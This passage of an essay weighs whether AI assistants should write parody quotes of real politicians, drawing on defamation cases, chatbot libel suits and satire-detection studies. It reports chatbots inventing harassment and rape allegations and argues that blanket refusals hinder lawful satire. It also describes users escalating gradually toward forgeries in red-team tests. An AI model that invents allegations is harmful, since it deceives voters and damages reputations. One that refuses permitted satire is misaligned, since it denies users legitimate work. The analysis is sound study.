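The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sounded sympathetic in 2019, explaining that the law applies the standard of a reasonable reader, not the "most gullible person on Facebook". But Novak ultimately lost. In *Anthony Novak v. City of Parma, Ohio* (2022), the court granted the officers qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits like his unless they violated a clearly established right. Impersonating the police is not protected speech. The judges did not decide whether deleting comments or reposting an official warning was protected, but found that no earlier case had clearly established that it was. They also doubted that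 the page had been worth a prosecution.

Novak asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and *The Onion*, the satirical newspaper, filed a brief supporting him in October 2022. The brief is itself a parody that opens with boasts about the paper's 4.3 trillion readers, but it also makes a serious argument about how parody works. A parodist imitates a form people trust, closely enough that the reader briefly believes it. The reader then notices that something is wrong and sees the original form differently. A label at the top prevents that moment of belief and spoils the joke. *The Onion* also argued that a label insults the reasonable reader, who can recognise parody without one.

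According to the Institute for Justice, the law firm that took up Novak's case, *The Babylon Bee* joined *The Onion* in arguing that the lack of a disclaimer should not give the police immunity. The *Bee* also published a joke brief claiming to support the police. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, so it never ruled on the argument.

*The Onion* is surely right about the mechanism. But its name appears above everything it publishes, and plenty of readers know from the name that they are reading parody, so it can leave the word "parody" out of an article. Most users of an assistant lack that advantage because the assistant's text comes without a masthead.

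Novak's deletions are also harder to defend than his missing label. Leaving off the label meant readers had to work out the joke themselves, and the deletions removed help that other people had offered them. He said he did this to deepen the satire, which may be true, but a forger would have made the same deletions.

### Both tests on the five requests

A politician who sues over an invented quote in the United States must therefore prove that a reasonable reader could take the quote as fact, that it damaged the politician's reputation, and that the publisher acted with actual malice. Applying these requirements to the five requests about Candidate A gives quite different results.

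The mock speech is an easy case because no reasonable reader will believe that Candidate A plans to move the coast inland. The label on the humour site removes any remaining doubt, so the question of actual malice doesn't arise.

The news parody is probably safe, but readers may not recognize it as parody from the premise alone, because governments do set up committees to examine other committees. The *Observer* included so many absurd details that its report as a whole was impossible to believe, and the report about Candidate A would need a few too. Even a reader who believed it might not think much worse of Candidate A, and a quote that doesn't damage a reputation isn't defamatory.

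The legal risk of the bare sentence about pensions depends on who receives it, because the D.C. Circuit reads a publication as its intended readers would understand it. The brother follows politics and knows the user's sense of humour, so he isn't misled and the user has nothing to fear from sending it to him. The neighbourhood group sees a photograph and a believable remark, with no sign that the quote is invented. Candidate A could argue that the quote makes the candidate seem contemptuous, which is the second kind of injury in *Masson*, and that the user knew people would believe it.

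The fake post does worse, because its format presents the words as Candidate A's own. *Isaacks* treats a label as one signal among many, so putting the word PARODY in the first line would help but wouldn't be decisive. An absurd remark would help more, and without either, the user would struggle to explain what made the post satire.

The fifty variants are hardest to defend if the user wants voters to believe them. That intent is close to the clearest case of actual malice the Texas court describes.

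So the law already separates most satire from most forgery, which supports the permissive view. However, defamation law protects reputations, and voters can be deceived without harm to anyone's reputation. Suppose an invented quote has Candidate A promising to double the state pension. Thousands of pensioners might believe it and vote for Candidate A, who would have trouble showing reputational damage after gaining supporters. Other laws might apply in some places, including statutes on election deepfakes, but an assistant that used defamation law as its only limit would write the quote.

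### Protection outside the United States

The actual-malice rule is American, but assistants have users everywhere. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, also protects political satire, though its test is less predictable. The court weighs freedom of expression against the target's reputation and asks whether restricting the satire was necessary in a democratic society.

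*Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007) concerned a painting by Otto Mühl that showed public figures, including several politicians, naked and engaged in sexual acts. Mühl painted the bodies and used enlarged newspaper photographs for the heads. One of the politicians, Walter Meischberger, won an Austrian court order that stopped the gallery from exhibiting the painting. The European Court of Human Rights found that the order violated the gallery's freedom of expression. It described satire as a form of artistic expression and social commentary that exaggerates and distorts to provoke, and noted that the painting obviously did not claim to depict reality.

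This resembles the reasoning in *Hustler*, and the mock speech would probably be protected under it. But the judges split four to three, even though nobody could have mistaken the painting for a record of events. A satirist in Vienna is therefore less certain of legal protection than one in Dallas, and a believable invented quote would be much harder to defend than the painting was. "No narrower than the law" sets a different limit in each country, and an assistant often doesn't know which country the joke is for.

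### From lawful to written

Even if the mock speech is lawful everywhere, that doesn't oblige Claude or ChatGPT to write it. The First Amendment restrains governments and doesn't entitle anyone to a private company's help. A human ghostwriter can turn down a job because the client is unpleasant or the joke is bad, and the client can still write the piece alone.

Defenders of the permissive view therefore need a reason for companies to help when they don't have to. The best one is probably Rehnquist's doubt about "outrageous" as a standard. Like a jury, an AI company that wants to refuse only the nasty or worthless jokes has no principled way to pick them out, so it will rely on its own tastes. The Constitution doesn't forbid that, but the results could be just as arbitrary as a jury's, and users can't appeal.

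Another argument is that the assistant deceives nobody by writing the sentence about pensions, because its only reader at that point is the user who requested it and knows Candidate A never said it. Other people can be deceived only if the user shares it, and the user has far more information about the audience than the model has. On this reasoning, the assistant is like a word processor, and responsibility belongs with the publisher. None of these cases involved an AI model, so this is not settled law.

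But holding people responsible after publication only works if someone can find and sue them. Farley had an employer, a byline and an editor who answered readers' questions, while someone who posts fifty fake quotes from throwaway accounts a week before a vote has none of these. The courts are also slow, and winning a libel case five years later would not reverse a politician's election loss. The *Observer* published its parody in November 1999 and won in September 2004. Masson's quotes appeared in December 1983, and the first of the two trials that followed his Supreme Court victory took place in 1993.

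Supporters of the permissive view can accept all this for the fifty variants and still object to what happens to the mock speech. They reply to the ghostwriter argument that if one comedy writer declines a job, hundreds of others might take it, and those who decline don't all do so for the same reason. But a handful of companies make the assistants that most people use, and each can apply one instruction to everyone at once. When Anthropic's app prompt steers Claude away from creative writing about real public figures, the effect is closer to that of a house rule at a very large publisher than to that of one writer's scruples. If several companies adopted similar instructions, a lawful kind of political writing could become noticeably harder to produce, even though no legislature had voted to restrict it.

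How much a refusal hinders people depends on how often assistants refuse and how easily people can switch. A user whom Claude turns down can try Grok or write the piece without an assistant. Anyone can type a single invented quote in about ten seconds, so a refusal hardly affects someone who wants to forge one. A long parody in a politician's voice, with good comic timing, is much harder for someone who has a political opinion but has never written comedy, and a refusal may mean that person never produces the piece.

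## The case for refusing

People who favour a blanket refusal to invent quotes from real politicians argue that an assistant cannot tell a humour writer from a forger. They would rather it refuse to invent quotes for any real person than trust it to guess. They can still accept that the speech about inland beaches is harmless and that a court would protect it. Anthropic's instruction that Claude "avoids" such writing in its apps is similar but less strict.

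### Quotes that come loose

Readers take quotation marks to mean that somebody said the words, as the court recognised in *Masson*. A cartoon of a minister asleep at a desk still looks like a cartoon however often people copy it, but a quote can lose the context that marks it as satire. People routinely take one sentence out of a long text and put a name beside it, and they do this to honest reporting as much as to parody.

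A parody that is safe as a whole can therefore contain a sentence that misleads when quoted alone. In the beach speech, Candidate A might say, "No family should have to drive two hours to see the sea," to introduce a plan to move the coast. Quoted alone, the line sounds like a transport pledge, because readers don't see the humour site's label or the absurd plan in the next paragraph.

Professionals often fail to catch bogus quotes in circulation. EFF, a digital-rights group, found that the founder of the technology site WinBuzzer had quoted EFF lawyer Corynne McSherry from an article she never wrote. He reused the quote in two later stories and admitted it was bogus only when EFF contacted him. Columbia Journalism Review reported that 15 of 53 posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a journalism fellow at the publisher Mediahuis, contained quotes that AI or someone else had made up. The AI Incident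 Database lists a 2026 book about truth in the age of AI whose author acknowledged numerous made-up or misattributed quotes.

None of these writers was joking, but their cases are relevant to satire. A satirist who leaves off a label relies on later readers to check the quote, and even these writers hadn't checked theirs.

Text also carries no reliable sign of where it came from. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) points out that OpenAI has adopted two systems, C2PA and SynthID, for recording the origin of AI-generated images, and that chatbot text has no equivalent. Researchers have tried hiding a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, but detecting it takes a fairly long passage, and an invented quote like "Pensioners have had it easy for too long" is only eight words.

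The best reply is that any speech can lose its context. An opponent can clip a sentence from Candidate A's real speech so that it means the opposite, and nobody concludes that assistants should stop transcribing speeches. Marking quotes as AI-written wouldn't help much either, since a fake quote typed by hand would have no mark. And a satirical quote taken out of context does damage only if people believe it and it matters. Wrongly believing that Candidate A wants shorter drives to the seaside does a voter little harm. Experiments could measure how often readers believe such quotes, and the case for refusing is much stronger if they often do.

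### One answer for everyone

A columnist who invents a quote is deciding about a single text, but a company that lets its assistant write believable invented quotes is deciding for everyone who asks, including people it would turn away if it knew who they were. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

Unlike a human satirist writing a single joke, an AI company has to consider everyone who might make the same request. Suppose 100,000 people ask for the bare sentence about pensions, and 99 per cent of them send it to friends who get the joke. The remaining 1,000 post it as real. The company can't pick them out because all the requests look the same, so a policy of helping produces 1,000 forgeries.

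These numbers are made up, and a defender of the permissive view would add another. If 990 of the 1,000 forgers would have typed the sentence themselves after a refusal, refusing prevents ten forgeries and turns away 99,000 honest people. An assistant's scale multiplies the harm from refusing as well as the harm from helping. The argument from scale does show that a company should think about its answer as a policy, but nobody can tell which policy is better without real figures.

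The company also can't sort users by stated purpose, because a forger can claim to be writing satire and the assistant can't check. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, from Katie Harbath's newsletter Anchor Change, lists how to know a user's intent among the questions about election prompts that nobody has fully answered. An assistant that refuses all requests for invented quotes doesn't need to know the user's intent, because lying about it gains the user nothing.

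That is a good argument against trusting users' promises, but a much weaker one against judging the text itself. A forger who claims to be a satirist gains nothing useful from an absurd speech about moving the coast. The lie helps only if the assistant writes something believable. Lying may also be risky, because the company can see an account's requests and close the account.

### Dean.Bot and consent

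In January 2024, before the New Hampshire primary, voters could talk to a chatbot that answered as Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination. According to Spectrum News (2024), the AI start-up Delphi built Dean.Bot for We Deserve Better, a super PAC. Super PACs can raise unlimited money to support a candidate but may not coordinate with the campaign. The bot ran on ChatGPT and carried a disclaimer that it was an AI tool, not the real Phillips.

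OpenAI removed Delphi's account and told reporters that its rules "disallow political campaigning, or impersonating an individual without consent". This was OpenAI's first known action against the use of its tools in a political campaign.

Delphi's co-founder, Dara Ladjevardian, said the company had "incorrectly" believed that OpenAI's terms allowed a group supporting Phillips to clone him. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* quotes him as saying that Delphi had not understood that the super PAC was not allowed to seek permission from the candidate it supports. The super PAC paying for the bot therefore could not get Phillips's consent.

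Dean.Bot was friendly to its subject and openly artificial, and OpenAI cut off its developer anyway. For someone who cares about consent, that was the right result. A politician is answerable for what he says, and a machine that improvises his opinions commits him to positions he hasn't taken. The disclaimer tells voters that an answer about taxes came from software, but they may still take it to be Phillips's policy.

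It is unclear from this case whether lack of consent would have been enough by itself, because OpenAI gave two grounds, and the ban on campaigning would have applied to the bot even if Phillips had approved it.

Consent is also a poor test for satire, because hardly anyone agrees to be ridiculed, and Jerry Falwell had not. If politicians could veto parodies of themselves, only those they found flattering would remain. Anthropic removed consent from its own impersonation rule in November 2026.

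Dean.Bot also differs from the mock speech in claiming to represent its subject. The super PAC wanted voters to learn what Phillips thought, whereas a parodist expects the audience to realise that Candidate A said nothing of the kind. If a parody is believable enough to mislead people, the main objection is deception, and requiring consent adds little to that objection. Consent matters more for the satirical chatbot that answers in Candidate A's voice, since nobody reads its answers before voters do.

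Refusal also had a limited effect on Dean.Bot. IBTimes UK reports that Delphi took the bot down after the suspension, but also that one of the super PAC's founders said Delphi had replaced ChatGPT with open-source technology. It isn't clear how long the bot stayed online, but its makers evidently had an alternative to ChatGPT.

### False stories that nobody requested

Companies also have reason to be nervous about politicians because their models have repeatedly made things up about them.

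In April 2024 a reader sent *City & State*, a magazine about New York politics, a screenshot in which Meta's chatbot described an invented sexual harassment scandal involving a state lawmaker. For *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* (2024), the magazine's reporters typed the names of more than a dozen lawmakers from both parties into the chatbot, each with the words "sexual harassment". The chatbot invented allegations, investigations and punishments, such as the loss of committee seats, for most of them. One answer criticised a top official's handling of allegations against a nonexistent senator, Chinedu Ochi.

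The wording of the question made a big difference. When reporters asked directly whether a lawmaker had faced such an accusation, the chatbot often answered correctly that it could find nothing. It also invented no stories about Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez or Chuck Schumer, who are far better known. That pattern is worrying for invented quotes because readers also know least about local politicians, so they are least able to notice when a quote sounds wrong.

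Meta replied that the technology was new and might not always return the response the company intended. City & State's *State AG demands answers about Meta AI chatbot's false accusations* (2024) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to demand answers.

Google had a similar problem with Gemma, a model it releases for developers to build on. When asked, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma produced a false allegation against Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, with links to news articles that did not exist. Miller (2025) reported her first letter to Google's chief executive in *Senate Republican demands Google shut down AI model over false rape allegation*. Google then withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, a site where people can try its models. According to Outlook Business, Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions,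 a use the company had not intended.

Blackburn was not satisfied, and in November her office published a second letter, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). By her account, Google had called the false statements "hallucinations" that no language model can avoid. She answered that Gemini, Google's main assistant, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, so Google evidently knew how to prevent this. She also pointed out that developers had already downloaded Gemma and could keep using it.

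Her first point is a good one and supports the case for caution, because it suggests that companies choose how much of this to tolerate. Her second point is a reason not to rely on refusals, since a company can't add refusals to a copy of a model already on somebody else's computer.

The third case involves real quotes. In May 2026 the evaluation company Forum AI published the results of testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on 3,136 prompts about news and politics. AI judges, which agreed with a panel of human experts 86 per cent of the time, found factual errors in about 30 per cent of the answers. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives an example in which Claude attributed two quotes about campaign strategy to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. The source, an NPR report, had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*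 reports that the four chatbots attributed quotes to the wrong public figures "hundreds of times", and that Claude was the worst. Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

A satirical quote that circulates without its context is harder to correct when chatbots get quotes wrong. Anchor Change describes a poll in which 43 per cent of voters who had used AI for political information, or might use it, said they would use it to check claims. A voter who suspects that Candidate A never said the line about pensions may well ask a chatbot that gets quotes wrong.

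But nobody in these cases had asked for satire, so a blanket refusal to write parody would not have prevented any of them. Dean.Bot was impersonation by supporters. Meta AI and Gemma gave false answers to people who had typed in a name or a question, and Claude mixed up two politicians. The remedy for false answers is a more accurate model, and even a perfectly accurate model could be excellent at writing fake quotes on request.

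The cases explain why companies are cautious. A screenshot of a joke the user requested can look exactly like a screenshot of an error, and a senator who sees it is unlikely to ask for the rest of the conversation. A company that has just apologised because its assistant invented a scandal will not want to explain that a user requested the latest invention. This gives the company a reason to refuse, but it has little to do with whether refusing benefits voters.

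### Who is liable for what a chatbot writes

The risk of lawsuits is another reason for caution. The law professor Eugene Volokh counted nine libel claims over AI output filed in US courts by June 2026 (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In principle, a politician could sue the company that made the model, a business that built a product on it, or the user who posted the text. The user's liability is the easiest to analyse, because posting a quote is ordinary publication. The recent cases concern the liability of the company that made the model.

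American websites usually rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects them from liability for what their users post. Volokh argues that the law doesn't cover text a company's own model writes, a view he discusses in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

The first of these cases to produce a substantial ruling went in the AI company's favour. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. The summary wrongly described the radio host Mark Walters as facing an embezzlement claim. Walters sued OpenAI, although Riehl had established within about 90 minutes that the claim was false and, as the ABA Journal notes, never published it.

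A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated warnings, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as fact. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless by industry standards or had acted with actual malice, and he conceded that he had suffered no damage. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) calls the case so weak that it teaches only limited lessons. But by Goldman's count, OpenAI's defence took at least six lawyers from three firms, so even a hopeless claim is expensive to defend against.

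Walters had argued that warnings could not excuse false statements. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who starts every story by admitting that it may not be true.

That objection may succeed in other courts. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements its AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge refused on 24 July to dismiss the case. Google cited *Walters*, but the Georgia court in that case had evidence about who read the text and which warnings they saw, which the Delaware judge did not yet have. Starbuck also said he had written to Google's legal department twice before the first of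 the 22 statements appeared. If the right people at Google knew about the falsehoods and did nothing, that could help prove actual malice.

The ruling doesn't establish that Google defamed anyone, because at this stage a Delaware plaintiff only has to show that winning is possible. For now, the judge accepted output from Google's own AI stating that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck couldn't reasonably call the AI's output habitually false and then rely on it for this claim.

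In September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois also allowed part of a case against Google to proceed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the author James Keene alleges that AI summaries in Google's search results described him as serving a life sentence for murder.

A Munich court has gone further and ruled against Google, whose AI summaries had linked two companies to an alleged fraud scheme. PPC Land reports that a similar answer appeared even after the companies sent a formal warning. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they combined material in ways that no single source had. Security Management reports that the court also held that AI output has no free-speech protection of its own, and that Google plans to appeal. If other courts agree, a company defending a parody in Germany might have to rely on its user's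 freedom of expression rather than its own.

A requested parody differs from all of these because the person who asked for it already knows it is false, whereas Riehl had to investigate before he could be sure the claims about Walters were false. As long as a mock speech stays in the conversation, it is hard to see how it could damage Candidate A's reputation.

The legal risk also depends on how the text is labelled. A warning that an answer "may be inaccurate" leaves the reader thinking it could well be true. Volokh argues on The Volokh Conspiracy that calling a text fiction or parody is different and may well work as a defence, because it tells the reader not to take the text as fact at all. But he also lists fabricated quotes among the strongest claims that people could bring against AI companies. A sentence about pensions that could be safe when labelled as parody could be dangerous as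 an answer to "What does Candidate A think about pensions?"

The law is less clear when a user requests a believable quote and then posts it as real. The user is the obvious defendant, and none of these rulings decides whether the company would also be liable. A cautious lawyer might worry most about complaints, because Volokh tentatively argues in *Large Libel Models?* that a company may meet the actual-malice standard if it learns that its software is producing a particular falsehood and refuses to act. If Candidate A's lawyers complain that an assistant keeps supplying the pensions quote, the company could reply that it supplies the quote only to people who ask for fiction. That sounds like a good answer, but no court in these cases has had to consider it.

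The law gives companies a fairly strong reason to avoid believable invented quotes without a label, but only a weak reason to refuse a mock speech. A company may still prefer to refuse both, because a rule based on names is easier to train and defend than one based on whether a joke is obvious.

### Typing it without help

The most common objection to the restrictive view is that a forger whom Claude turns down can write the bare sentence about pensions alone in a few seconds.

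One argument for refusing is that a company is responsible for what it helps with, even if the same thing would have happened anyway. A printer, for example, can turn down a forged leaflet even if another printer would take the job. This is a reasonable position for a company to take about its own conduct, but even on this view, the refusal may protect nobody.

If a forger can type a fake quote in a few seconds without an AI assistant, so can a satirist. Refusing to write the bare sentence therefore takes little from an honest user, and it spares the company behind the assistant from having written the quote.

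The case for refusing holds for a single invented quote on its own, and it is stronger for a request for fifty variants. A person would need an hour or two to write fifty differently worded quotes that all sound like the same politician, while an assistant would need less than a minute, so a refusal might slow a forger down, at least until the forger tries an open model. The case doesn't hold for a mock speech, because a forger has no use for one and an amateur satirist may be unable to write it without help.

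## The case for helping when the joke is unmistakable

Supporters of the middle view start from the fact that an assistant can't check who wants an invented quote but does control what it writes. They want it to help by default, and to write something that nobody could mistake for Candidate A's real words, such as a speech about moving the coast. That gives a satirist a joke without giving a forger a believable quote. They would have the assistant decline only when the user insists on a quote that people will believe.

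People often repeat quotes without the text around them, so a useful check is to imagine only the quoted words with Candidate A's name after them.

### Six techniques and what they cost

Exaggeration passes that check best, because it can be part of the quote itself. If Candidate A promises to review the bus timetable, readers may believe the quote, but a promise to abolish Tuesdays because the buses run late on them is plainly a joke. But exaggeration makes the satire less precise, because no real politician wants to abolish Tuesdays, and readers learn less from the joke about what is wrong with Candidate A.

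Some kinds of exaggeration are easier to spot than others. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) borrows four types of narrator from literary theory, including the naif, who reports something dreadful without noticing, and the madman, who gets far too worked up about something trivial. For a one-sentence quote, the madman is probably safer because the wording itself shows the exaggeration, while the naif is funny only to readers who already know that what he describes is dreadful.

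A visible label is the easiest way to signal satire. *The Onion* objects that a label at the top spoils the joke. A label at the bottom spoils less, but people who stop reading early miss it, and either label is lost when someone copies out a single line.

A label inside the quoted passage stays with it when the passage is copied. For example, Candidate A can say, "and I say this purely as a parody of myself", halfway through a sentence. But the interruption weakens the comic timing, and repeating it in the same speech would be tedious.

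The assistant can also give the line to a fictional stand-in, such as Sir Digby Thrift, Minister for Other People's Savings. This suits the Claude app, where Anthropic tells Claude that it is happy to write about fictional characters. But the joke is weaker if readers don't recognise the target, and a very thin disguise raises the question of whether the stand-in is really different from the politician. For drawings of protected characters, Anthropic tells Claude not to swap in "alternative" elements that still add up to the same figure. It gives no such instruction for politicians, and one would make this kind of satire difficult because readers need to recognise the person behind the stand-in.

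A clearly comic setting takes very little away from the joke. For example, a satirical piece could have Candidate A lose an argument about pension reform to a parking meter. But if someone copies only the quote, readers won't see the setting that shows it is a joke.

The assistant can also leave out the handle, time stamp and letterhead so that the text doesn't look like a screenshot or an official statement. This doesn't weaken a satirical speech, but most of the joke in a news parody comes from imitating the format, so there the assistant might keep the format and use an invented newspaper.

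### Rewriting the pensions line

A one-sentence quote with no context is the hard case because the user wants it to sound real, and that is also why readers might believe it. "Pensioners have had it easy for too long" fits such a request but has no room for a sign that it is satire.

The first step is to work out what the joke is about. Presumably the user thinks Candidate A is callous towards old people. A rewrite can keep the callousness even though it has to give up the believability, and the obvious way to start is to add an absurd ending:

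> "Pensioners have had it easy for too long, so from April every stairlift will only go down."

This is funnier than the original, and nobody would believe the whole sentence. But the first eight words are the original quote, untouched, and anyone who copies as far as the comma has the forgery. The absurd part has to be the main claim:

> "From April, every stairlift in the country will only go down."

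The piece no longer contains a believable insult that someone could quote out of context. The reader has to infer Candidate A's opinion of pensioners from the stairlifts, which is fair to ask of someone reading satire.

A third version keeps the original wording and puts the label in the middle:

> "Pensioners, and I say this purely as a parody of myself, have had it easy for too long."

Copying either half of the quote gives a broken sentence. To get a usable fake, someone has to remove the middle and join the two halves, and people don't do that by accident. The drawback is that an interrupted quote isn't very funny.

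Attributing the original line to Sir Digby Thrift offers less protection than it seems to. The line itself is still believable, so the protection lasts only as long as his name stays attached.

The stairlift line on its own is the best of these. The assistant can offer it with a short note that the remark is deliberately too silly to pass as real. If the user replies that the quote has to sound real, the assistant declines to write that version but still offers the silly one.

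All three people who might have typed the request get the same answer. The user with the politically minded brother has a joke to send, although the brother won't wonder, even briefly, whether Candidate A really said it. The teacher wanted a believable fake for a lesson on checking sources, and can use Sir Digby, because the pupils can check whether he exists. The third user can still post the line under a photograph of Candidate A, but the neighbourhood group will read it as a joke about stairlifts. The first two lose something, but either can write the sentence they originally wanted without help.

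### The other four requests

The assistant should write the mock speech. It can keep the line about driving two hours to see the sea, which is harmless even if someone believes it, but a believable line about closing hospitals would be worth changing.

The assistant should also write the news parody and keep its deadpan tone. The premise alone may not make the joke obvious, so the quotes need to be more absurd. Candidate A could say, "We have now lost eleven committees, and the twelfth left this morning to look for them." The assistant can offer a satire label and let the user decide where to put it. A Claude user would be wise to accept the label, because Anthropic's exemption depends on clear disclosure.

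The main problem with the fake post is its layout. The assistant can write the joke as plain text, or as a post from an obviously invented account. People who hold the middle view could reasonably disagree about putting the stairlift line in the layout of a post from Candidate A. The remark is obviously a joke, but people only glance at posts, and a name and handle do a lot to make one look real. Declining the layout seems better, since the joke works without a time stamp.

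The assistant should decline to write fifty believable variants, whatever the stated purpose. This rule allows fifty absurd ones, because the number matters much less when none of them can deceive anyone. Posting them all in the week before the vote might still break OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging, because the ban's wording, as quoted in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026), doesn't depend on whether anyone is fooled.

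### Can a model tell when a joke is obvious?

All of this relies on the assistant's judgement of what people will believe, and models used to be poor at recognising satire. *SaRoCo* (Rogoz, Găman and Ionescu, 2021) found that people could tell satirical Romanian news articles from real ones 87 per cent of the time, while the best models managed less than 73 per cent. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025), a report from a 2023 summer school, describes a test in which ChatGPT was given a hundred headlines, half of them from *The Onion*. It recognised only 28 of the 50 jokes, and missed "NASA Now Almost Positive Mars Is Rocky".

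Current models understand whole satirical articles very well. Gupta and colleagues gave two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models 100 articles from *The Betoota Advocate*, an Australian satirical site, and asked them what each article was mocking and how. Another model marked the answers out of five. With an ordinary prompt, the two models averaged 4.91 and 4.98 for their explanations, and 4.08 and 4.48 for naming the real-world target. Every article was satirical, though, so these results don't measure whether the models would have noticed the satire without being asked about it.

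Small open models did far worse in the same study and often restated invented characters and events as fact. *Phare* (2025), a safety benchmark, tests for a related failure, in which a model answers a serious question by repeating a satirical claim, such as that yoga is the second most common cause of death in the United States.

Satire is much harder to detect in single sentences than in articles. Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) tested models on individual sentences from Romanian satirical and factual news, with all names removed, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*. A perfect score was 100, and random guessing would score roughly 50. GPT-5 mini scored 71.3 and the newer GPT-6 Luna 68.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 on a smaller set of sentences that mixed Romanian with another language.

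An assistant working in English and given Candidate A's name would presumably do better. But the pensions line is also a single sentence with no surrounding text. Smădu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the clues to satire are unevenly spread through an article, so a single sentence may contain none.

Mistaking a believable line for an obvious joke is worse than missing an obvious joke, because it leads the assistant to supply a usable forgery rather than just add an absurdity the user didn't need. GPT-5 mini often made the worse mistake in the mixed-language tests, classing between 26 and 30 per cent of the factual sentences as satire. That is a good reason for an assistant not to rely on its own judgement of whether a single line is obviously comic. It would be safer to check whether any politician, however foolish, might seriously propose what the line describes.

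Research on separating satire from disinformation seems more encouraging. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2025), in *WISE*, trained small models on 20,000 Reddit post titles, half satirical and half misleading or manipulated, and the best model classified 87.58 per cent correctly. However, a classifier can score well by learning the habits of particular sources, and Smădu and colleagues report that McHardy and colleagues found earlier satire detectors doing this in 2019.

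*FakeSpotter* (2026), which presents a misinformation detector, describes the problem as structural because satire and misinformation share features such as emotional language and villains, and a program given only the wording has no access to the author's intent. *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs* (2025) found that language models wrongly flagged very few Reddit posts as health misinformation overall, but often misclassified the sarcastic and comic ones.

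An assistant writing a parody has an easier task than these detectors because it doesn't have to work out whether the quote is invented, and it can add clues until the joke is plain. But it does have to predict whether a stranger would believe the result, and none of these studies tests that.

### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic's set of 600 prompts, based on how people talk to Claude about elections, is the closest thing to a test of how an assistant handles election requests. An appropriate response meant helping with the legitimate half and declining the harmful half, which included attempts to generate election misinformation. In the April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100 per cent of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent.

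Anthropic separately tested how its models handle influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to manipulate public opinion through fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. Simulated users worked towards their goal over several messages, as a real operator might. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90 per cent. These lower scores are more relevant to satire than the near-perfect ones, because a user who wants a forgery can start with a harmless joke and ask for a slightly more realistic version each time. Bernard notes that Anthropic tested the models without system prompts and monitoring, so the results may differ in the app.

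Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts, and its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's test results, gives no example of satire either. Anthropic repeated the 600-prompt test and added twelve longer scenarios, each run ten times, including writing code to help clone an elected official's voice and packaging fabricated election claims as viral content. Opus 5 declined every harmful single request and handled 91 per cent of the longer conversations appropriately.

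In one system card example that comes close to comedy, Opus 5 declined to draft tweets from fictional personas reacting to a debate, explaining that the tweets could serve as templates for astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Anthropic presents this as an improvement, and it may well be one, but a comedy writer could have sent the same request. An assistant following the middle view would have offered personas that nobody could mistake for voters, such as a horse.

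Good results for one model also don't guarantee good results for the next. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had, though in general safety tests rather than the election test.

To test the middle view properly, researchers could ask an assistant for the pensions line in fifty different ways, show the answers to strangers without any context, and count how many believed the quotes were real.

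### Subtle jokes and deleted labels

A rule based on plausibility seems to favour crude humour, because some of the best political satire is close to what the politician would really say. Candidate A might say, "I welcome all questions, and my office will let you know which ones." The line works because it is nearly believable, and an assistant that insisted on something impossible would ruin it.

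The assistant doesn't have to make every line absurd. In a labelled speech with a ridiculous premise, the line about questions can stay as it is, since it would do little damage if someone shared it without the rest of the speech. The rule mostly affects standalone lines that are believable and harmful. Obvious jokes don't have to be crude, as the stairlift example shows.

The objection still has some force, because models asked to be funny can exaggerate the wrong things. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) compared serious headlines with satirical versions written by older models. When GPT-4 wrote the satire, the share of headlines containing stereotypes rose from 8.5 to 13.8 per cent, and the headlines people found funny were more likely to contain them. An assistant told only to exaggerate might therefore make fun of Candidate A's accent, so it needs to exaggerate the candidate's policies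 and conduct instead.

Models may also miss subtle satire. *Deceptive Humor* (2025) describes a model that rated a strongly satirical comment as mild because the satire was indirect. An assistant that makes this mistake will add absurd details to a parody that was fine without them. The user can ask the assistant to remove them, which is annoying but better than a refusal. But the user still can't get a believable one-liner with no context. For that kind of joke, helping only when the joke is unmistakable is as restrictive as a blanket refusal.

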